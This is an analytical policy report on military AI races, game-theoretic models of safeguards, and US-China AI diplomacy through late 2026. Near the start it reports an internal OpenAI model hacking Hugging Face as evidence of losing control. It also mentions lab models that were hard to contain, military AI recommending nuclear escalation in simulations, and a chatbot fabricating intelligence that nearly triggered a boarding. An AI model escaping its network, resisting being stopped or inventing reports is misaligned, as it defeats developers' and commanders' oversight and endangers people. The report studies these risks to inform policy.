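The military advantage of speed is harder to separate from its danger. Warships already carry guns that, once the crew has switched them on, fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that human control becomes harder to maintain as fighting accelerates, and that two sides' systems could trigger each other, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. A safeguard that adds a delay takes away the speed the commander wanted. But few military decisions have to be made in seconds, and a government deciding whether to escalate a war usually benefits from more time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites studies in which military AI systems recommended more aggressive actions than human strategists did, including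 nuclear escalation in simulated conflicts.

An AI system that is useful for cyber offence is also dangerous to its developer, because it can use nearly the same skills to break out of its own network as to break into a rival's. One example is the July 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, called it "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

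The Chinese developer Moonshot has provided a rare measurement of how much capability a safeguard removes. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a tenth of the score, but the model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent, and most of the danger remained. The military loss could be larger than a tenth if the model now fails at the hardest attacks, which an intelligence service would probably value most. But the Chinese armed forces could train their own version with the missing material put back.

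Developers can also restrict who uses an ability instead of removing it. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that approved American users could still get the more capable Mythos 5 that July. This protects the public and gives up almost no military advantage. It does little to prevent approved users from losing control of their model, which keeps the full ability.

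Long independent tasks leave more time for safeguards. When an AI spends days planning supplies or sifting intelligence, the work is seldom urgent, and a ten-minute review after every hour would make the job take only 17 per cent longer. It is harder to ensure that the reviewer understands the work well enough to notice a problem. Militaries may also drop the reviews in wartime. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesises that even conflicts between smaller powers make speed, scale and autonomy seem more valuable, so officials may give AI systems riskier permissions and access to sensitive data. The paper also acknowledges that AI could instead strengthen institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption.

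The ability to keep operating after losing contact makes a weapon useful in war, but also hard to stop. An enemy will try to jam or fake any signal that switches the weapon off, so its owner wants it to ignore doubtful orders. Governments have faced the same problem with people. In the 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, although he knew that this made an unintended war more likely. A drone or torpedo eventually runs out of fuel, but software has no such limit. A cyberweapon that copies itself to new machines faster than the enemy can delete it may also spread faster than its owner can recall it.

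Military advantage and the risk of losing control are probably most closely linked in AI that improves AI. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. If that pace continued, a rival that kept to the old methods would fall behind each year by about a year of its own progress. Faster progress also increases the danger, because researchers have less time to understand each model before it helps build the next one.

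But a state would benefit from that lead only if it kept control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage over rivals depends on such control, and that rapid self-improvement makes keeping it less likely. The expected benefit of the lead is therefore smaller than it looks. Whether this changes a government's decision depends on how likely it considers a loss of control.

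### When would a state keep a safeguard without a treaty?

Suppose Arden and Belmar, the two invented rivals, each have a safeguard that slows their military AI. If only one state drops its safeguard, it gains 5 points and its rival loses 5. If both do, neither gains an advantage. Each state that drops its safeguard also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100 points.

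| | Belmar keeps the safeguard | Belmar drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden keeps the safeguard** | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| **Arden drops it** | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

If Arden alone drops the safeguard, it gains 5 points of advantage but loses 2 in expected harm, because it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do each state 100 points of harm. Belmar loses 5 points of advantage and bears the same expected harm. Each state does better by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, so both drop it, and each ends up 4 points worse off than if both had kept it. A disaster in this example is 20 times as bad as falling behind, but both states still risk it because neither adds much to the chance that it will happen.

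The result changes if a disaster would do more than 250 points of harm. Dropping the safeguard always gains Arden 5 points, either as an advantage or by avoiding a disadvantage, but it also loses Arden 2 per cent of the harm from a disaster, which is 5 points when the harm is 250. If the harm is 300 and Belmar keeps its safeguard, Arden gets 0 by keeping its own and −1 by dropping it. If Belmar has dropped its safeguard, Arden gets −11 by keeping its own and −12 by dropping it.

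Above 250, then, a rule requiring the safeguard is a costless prohibition. Arden's planners would answer no to both earlier questions, because they would keep the safeguard whether or not Belmar did. Arden keeps it because of the danger from its own AI, not in return for Belmar's restraint.

The planners have to rely on their own estimate of the risk, since nobody can observe the true risk in advance. If they think dropping the safeguard adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, they will keep it when the loss from a disaster would exceed 100. If they think it adds only half a point, the loss would have to exceed 1,000. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose both expect a disaster to mean a loss of 300, but Arden puts the added risk at 2 points and Belmar at only 1. Arden keeps the safeguard, while Belmar expects to gain 5 by dropping it and lose only 3. The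 same red line would then require Arden to do only what it would do anyway, while Belmar would have to give up an expected net gain of 2.

The example moves straight from a prisoners' dilemma to a rule that requires no sacrifice because falling behind hurts a state exactly as much as getting ahead helps it. If falling behind meant losing 8 points, Arden would keep the safeguard when a disaster meant losing more than 250 points, provided Belmar kept it too. If Belmar did not, the threshold would rise to 400. Between 250 and 400, the two states would have a coordination problem, and an agreement could help simply by convincing each that the other would keep the safeguard.

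### What models of an AI race assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more elaborate version of this choice, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

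When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The team also runs a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which it expects to do one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams. These effects balance when

*se* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ *en*

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

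| Conditions | Teams know nothing about capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a larger role for skill both make the race safer. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the first row rises to 80. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model because a team has more reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. This is a problem for arms control, which usually tries to give rivals better information about each other.

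At *e* = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so a disaster would leave a losing team no worse off. Some governments in a major war may see it that way. Hinton has in mind governments that would much rather lose a race than lose control. Their *e* is low, so the model predicts that they will take fewer risks.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of these assumptions but adds luck. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little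 safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy in this model unless the race is highly decisive.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates improved, the United States spent far more and kept its work secret. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which they had earlier judged improbable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The loser's AI likely could, since both sides would probably run powerful systems.

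In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can deploy a technology early or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind usually waits if the rivalry is moderate or it has little chance of winning. In a bitter rivalry, a state that is behind but still capable may gamble on a risky version. Making the technology safer can also reduce risk less than expected, because states may respond by using versions they had thought too dangerous. Armed forces with better methods for controlling AI could likewise give their systems more freedom, until much of the original risk returned.

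A more recent model gives the harm from a catastrophe its own variable, which can be larger than the value of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the model's formulas imply that a state should answer a pause with a pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If it would be at least about 8.9 times that value, the state should pause even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, each state should pause only if the other does, so they have a coordination problem. If the technology is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

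*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly calls the race a trust dilemma, not a prisoners' dilemma, because racing itself makes both war and a loss of control more likely. But Roussel and colleagues make restraint look rather attractive by assuming that a pause removes the danger completely and that a state that pauses can still win. One of them, Aguirre, campaigns against superintelligence. They still acknowledge that competition dominates at present, and argue only that a pause may be closer to states' interests than critics think.

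In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about large disasters. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and the state that comes second gets almost nothing. If Arden waits, Belmar will deploy its AI, and a disaster caused by Belmar's AI would hurt Arden just as much as one caused by its own. Because Arden faces the same harm from a disaster whether it waits or not, the prospect of a bigger disaster doesn't deter either state from deploying.

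The disagreement depends on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In the example with Arden and Belmar, each state that drops its safeguard adds 2 percentage points of risk, so keeping one always lowers the risk. If instead the first unsafe system adds the full 2 points and a second adds nothing, Arden will drop its safeguard once it is certain that Belmar will deploy an unsafe system, even if a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000. The first assumption seems better for armed forces that will use many AI systems over many years, while the second, which is Tan's, is more plausible for a short race to a single superintelligent system.

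Timing also matters. Tan contrasts this result with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND. They model the choice before a race begins, and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from AI that departs from its makers' intentions exceeds the advantage of being first. If both models are right, a government might accept a red line early but have no reason to keep to it once it believes its rival is about to win, even if the danger is huge.

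In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms always race if the risk is low, restrain themselves if it is high, and may do either at intermediate levels. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, better information about a rival helps, because a firm that can hide new capabilities can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

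AI companies hide a great deal. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival government that judged American progress by public products would greatly underestimate it.

### Would a commander want an AI that nobody can stop?

One reply is that an uncontrollable AI is a poor weapon. Commanders want equipment that does what they order. A drone that attacks its own side or an AI planner that ignores instructions could lose a battle, so the armed forces have their own reasons to test such systems and reject those that fail. Similarly, MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington and Beijing have each kept human control over nuclear weapons for their own reasons rather than as a concession to the other.

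The reply is strongest where failures are frequent, easy to see, and harmful mainly to the side using the weapon. Testing will then reveal the problem, and fixing it improves the weapon. The Axios report gives this view some support. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But the companies had already built these models, so the danger had delayed their release more than their development.

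However, a commander's own experience is a very poor guide to whether a weapon is safe enough when failures are rare but would harm the whole world. Suppose a military AI escapes control once in every 10,000 missions. Any one commander would consider it extremely reliable and would probably never see it fail in their career. But over 200 missions, the chance of at least one escape is about 2 per cent, the same added risk that Arden and Belmar were willing to accept.

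An AI could also be reliable without being under control, if it carried out its orders perfectly for years but was impossible to stop when the orders changed. A commander may even like an AI that is hard to stop, since a weapon that its owner can easily interrupt may be easy for the enemy to interrupt too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for the kind of disobedience soldiers are capable of. It also suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control. Arden has this interest in the example above, because it loses 2 points from added danger, as well as 5 from lost advantage, when Belmar drops its safeguard.

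Competition is most likely to override caution when a government expects to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the two-state example, a state that valued the advantage at 50 points instead of 5 would keep its safeguard only if a disaster would lose it more than 2,500 points. A war could lead a state to value the advantage more and drop its safeguard, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed.

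If commanders value control because it makes weapons more reliable, they also have a reason to keep methods that improve it secret from rivals. The Center for American Progress maintains, by contrast, that better methods give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage. Methods that only stop an AI from escaping would be easier to share than methods that also make it follow complicated orders more faithfully, but many techniques probably do some of both.

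## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what did it cost them?

The United States and China have said several times since 2024 that people should stay in control of AI, but neither appears to have given up any military capability by saying so. None of these statements is a treaty. Most appear only in each government's own account of a meeting, and the two accounts do not always match.

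### A promise about nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported this afterwards.

The United States had already decided to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before it agreed to do so with China. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system that could order retaliation if an attack left the president too little time to decide. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back. The government's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, whatever rivals did, so by the test used earlier, the United States gave up nothing militarily by agreeing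 with China.

China publishes much less about its nuclear planning than the United States does. Its leaders have traditionally kept tight control of the weapons, storing most warheads apart from the missiles. But the Pentagon reports that China is building early-warning systems that would let it launch before incoming missiles land. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide, which would make automation more tempting. China may therefore have given up slightly more future freedom to automate than the United States did.

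The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to look for signs of an attack, judge how serious it is and suggest a response. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said a few weeks before the Lima meeting that AI would improve decisions about these weapons but must never make those decisions. The promise allows AI to be used in this way.

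### Two summits in 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 probably did not produce an AI pact, although some news aggregators have since reported that he and Xi signed one there. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Fudan University (2026) was enthusiastic about the visit but credited it only with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In July, Asia Times (2026) still described official AI talks as something the two governments planned to hold. The visit led to no known commitment on AI, so there is no cost to either country to measure.

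During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

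A dialogue or hotline doesn't require either side to give up a weapon, although using it could be embarrassing, as with the nuclear accident warnings that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1971. But that agreement described the events that required a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which AI incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. If each government can decide for itself what counts as an incident, it can avoid reporting anything embarrassing.

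In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang calls this the main unsettled dispute. Wang writes that China does not want the United States alone to define a serious threat to national security, and that it had not clearly committed itself to the hotline. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that the channel will be useful, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

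Both governments may nevertheless have had a practical reason to want the channel. Wang recounts a CNN report, published the week before the summit, that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the agreement.

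During the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Bresnick thinks that neither government wants to slow AI development and that binding rules on both are not under consideration for now. He adds that China suspects the United States talks about safety to keep China in second place.

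### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Most of what is known about their military AI understanding comes from a television interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that this had "nothing to do with competition".

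These versions would restrict an army very differently:

| What the promise might require | What would still be allowed | Military sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders the start of a major operation | Thousands of drones that choose their own targets after that order | Almost none |
| A person approves each attack | Drones that navigate by themselves but wait for permission to fire | Considerable |
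| A person takes part in every military decision AI makes | AI that only gives advice | Very large, since it would rule out automatic defence against missiles |

Existing policy in both countries fits the first reading. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these as weapons that, among other features, kill indiscriminately and can't be switched off by anyone, so hardly any real weapon would qualify.

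The programmes under way suggest the same thing. The Pentagon is creating a command for large numbers of drones, and China said in its 2019 defence white paper that it expected "intelligent" warfare soon. Neither country is known to plan to let a machine decide whether to begin a major operation. If that is all they promised to avoid, they gave up nothing. Under either of the other two readings, the promise would disrupt both countries' plans, but neither government has announced a change to any weapons programme because of the meeting.

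The word "involved" also sets a weak requirement. People were involved throughout the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, since an analyst asked the chatbot for the report and officers acted on it. The operation would have satisfied Bessent's rule even if troops had boarded the ship because of the chatbot's mistake.

China's account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed, and does not mention military operations. The longer Chinese version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same single sentence on the subject. The omission of military AI is noticeable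 because this version does list a joint decision, to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

China may have agreed in private and chosen not to announce it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a more specific agreement. The second explanation has some precedent. In September the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but in the Chinese account of Shenzhen only Trump uses that term, and Xi still says "artificial intelligence".

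No joint text on AI is publicly known. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration the same day, but none of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concerns AI. The three leaders repeated the statement from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

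Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the aggregator BigGo Finance, made this sound like a settled agreement, but also quoted Trump as saying "we didn't get into the definition". Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work.

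The new promise Bessent described covers far more military activity than the Lima promise, but it is less well established. Both governments reported the Lima promise, while only the US has described the new one, through its Treasury secretary rather than the Pentagon.

### Talking about safety while restricting chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

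Washington's willingness to give up sales to hold back a rival's AI is good evidence that it thinks more computing power would make that rival stronger. Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen outcome, as Bessent described it, limits how much computing power either country may use or how capable its models may become. Wang reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip controls off the agenda of the talks before the September summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still unresolved in November.

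Some Chinese commentators accept this separation. Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, argues that it would be unrealistic to ask either country to stop competing over chips, leading models or military technology, and suggests cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as safety tests. Bessent took a similar line before the Shenzhen meeting, when he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could be more valuable than a promise about human involvement, but it may also reveal what each side's models can do. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

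All of this fits the sceptics' claim very well. The two governments have agreed to talk and to keep doing what they already did, and their agreements leave out the things they are competing over.

### Cheap promises that governments refused

Governments have turned down several mild texts on military AI. These refusals are consistent with the sceptics' claim that rivals sign only bans that require no military sacrifice, because that claim doesn't imply that rivals will sign every such ban. The refusals are a bigger problem for people who, like Geoffrey Hinton, expect governments to cooperate wherever their interests are aligned.

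Several of these texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | Voted against | Did not support |
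| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it, and gave little public explanation. The blueprint called for human control over nuclear weapons, and Xi affirmed something very similar with Biden two months later, so that general idea was probably not what kept China from endorsing it.

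The wording may explain why China declined the Seoul text but accepted the Lima statement. The Seoul text covered all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covered only the decision. An AI system that reads radar data informs the decision without making it, so the Seoul wording could restrict it. The setting may also have mattered, because in Seoul China would have been joining a text shaped largely by American allies, while in Lima Xi was dealing with the American president as an equal. We cannot tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

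The American refusal to endorse the A Coruña summit's declaration is easier to explain. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, a list of 20 principles about human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts, and its armed forces already claimed to follow most of these principles. The main change was the president. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a prisoners' dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries. That may explain why some governments hesitated, but not why the United States reversed its position on such mild principles.

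### The UN vote on nuclear command

The UN vote is the most surprising refusal, because the United States had already promised much of what the resolution asked for. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

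The resolution asked nuclear powers to affirm in published policies that people would keep control of their nuclear systems "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, which is more than a promise not to let a machine launch missiles. A government that intends to keep its weapons has little wish to endorse a step towards abolishing them. Published policies would also give other countries a standard for criticising how it uses AI in early warning or planning. These commitments would limit a government's freedom of action, but they would not have required the United States to scrap a weapon or leave to people a decision it had meant to automate.

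Russia may have had more at stake. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. It reportedly relied on a small crew in a bunker, so a rule about human control might not have forbidden it. But Moscow probably would not have welcomed questions about how it works.

The Trump administration also objected to the UN's role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. An administration with this view could vote against a resolution whose main demand it already met, so the vote was poor evidence that Washington wanted to automate its nuclear weapons.

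### Autonomous weapons

Rules on autonomous weapons are different because they could require a military sacrifice. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on continuing talks about these weapons. A year later, the disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both voting against it. Both countries' armed forces already had a use for drones before the 2024 vote, so the American change again looks mainly political.

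The next test was a Geneva conference of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the bans on blinding lasers and undetectable fragments. The conference decides by consensus, so there was no vote. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met, it agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference left open whether the text would be legally binding.

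The United States and Russia have long opposed binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law, which forbids armies to attack civilians deliberately, is enough. That is a serious legal position, but it also protects their military plans. Russia is using large numbers of drones against Ukraine and the Pentagon wants large numbers too. Both would lose a lot if a binding rule required a person to approve each attack, so the sceptics' explanation fits this case well.

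The military explanation works much less well for the other refusals. Broader wording may have deterred China in Seoul and the nuclear powers at the UN, but so might distrust of the countries promoting the texts. Domestic politics best explains why Washington turned against the REAIM summits. Bessent's promise avoided nearly all of these obstacles, since it had no published text, no role for the UN and no definition of "involved". The Geneva talks could eventually turn a similar promise into law, a step Washington has long opposed.

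## Is a minimal AI agreement better than none?

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting seems to require nothing new of either country. American and Chinese experts disagree about whether agreements like this are a useful start or a trap. Most of the American experts want to keep talking, and hardly any would trade advanced chips for Chinese safety promises. They differ mainly over whether the talks should eventually limit what either country builds.

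### Limits later, or no limits at all

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, thinks no worthwhile deal is possible yet. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States, and he expects it to refuse any limit that would keep it behind because it believes it can catch up. He would tighten chip controls until the gap is 18 to 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own in return for "even modest constraints" on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, quote this exchange as a goal for the current talks, but McGuire wants it only after chip controls have widened the gap.

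McGuire largely agrees with the sceptics that rival states accept only prohibitions that require no military sacrifice. He says human control of nuclear weapons is probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. His solution is to reduce what China would lose by agreeing to slow the race, since a country with no hope of winning has less to give up.

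Cold War history only partly supports this. Fear of American technology helped persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defence, but the Soviets accepted a freeze on missiles only once they were no longer behind. A long lead might also make the United States less willing to accept limits, as when the Defense Department demanded four missile defence sites for every Soviet one.

McGuire relies on detecting cheating rather than on trust. He says an agreement with China would be impossible to verify today, but he expects superior American models to make China fear detection later. He doesn't explain how those models would find hidden research.

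His plan also needs time and effective chip controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that they have already failed, according to The Wire China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. McGuire replies that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If the gap does not grow under much tighter controls, or if China accepts a real limit while it is still close behind, his argument will look much weaker.

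In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But they would threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries, instead of first trying to widen the American lead.

MacCarthy and Schonander think any such bargain wrongly treats risk reduction as arms control. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing and containing models, without either side giving anything up in return. Red lines might follow once the two sides have built some confidence.

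An exchange of this kind can change behaviour without a deal. In the earlier example, Arden settled for basic precautions because it would lose 7 points by taking strict ones. If Belmar showed Arden a method that reduced that loss to less than 5 points, Arden would adopt strict precautions whatever Belmar did.

Better methods help much less when the only adequate precaution is to delay a powerful model, because each country still wants the other to be the one that delays. The Brookings plan also assumes that there is time to build confidence gradually. It borrows the idea of acting "in parallel" from Sheehan, who admits that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. If several rounds of talks led neither country to test or contain its models differently, that would be good evidence against the approach.

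Other Americans think signing anything enforceable would only slow the United States. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warns that these could drift into binding limits that China would evade. It cites the secret Soviet germ weapons programme and Japan's departure from the naval treaties, which left the other navies with ships designed around limits Japan no longer accepted.

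The germ weapons example is weak because the United States had already renounced those weapons. The naval example is better, but without a treaty Japan would also have been free to build, and could have started sooner. Large clusters of chips come close to being an AI equivalent of naval tonnage, which R Street says does not exist. If China kept to an AI limit when it was inconvenient, and the United States could check this, that would be strong evidence against R Street's view.

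Some politicians worry about even holding talks with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks.

### Crisis rules and loss of control

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants a system for managing crises, with defined red lines. It would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists.

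These lines would require very different sacrifices. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, but both want to keep hacking each other. A line on model theft would mainly restrict China, whose companies Washington accuses of copying American models. Triolo does not call this arms control, but a line on military escalation would limit what armed forces may do. If the two governments can define lines only for terrorists and criminals, his proposal will have proved too ambitious. Bessent described the May talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which suggests the lines may be that narrow.

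The Center for American Progress wanted officials to discuss loss of control explicitly in September 2026, starting with an American briefing on how an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. It proposed five results: an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing development, a joint declaration that safety research should be public, and a statement by the two presidents. It assumes that fear of losing control can motivate both governments even if they don't trust each other, and that safety research lacks time more than anything else.

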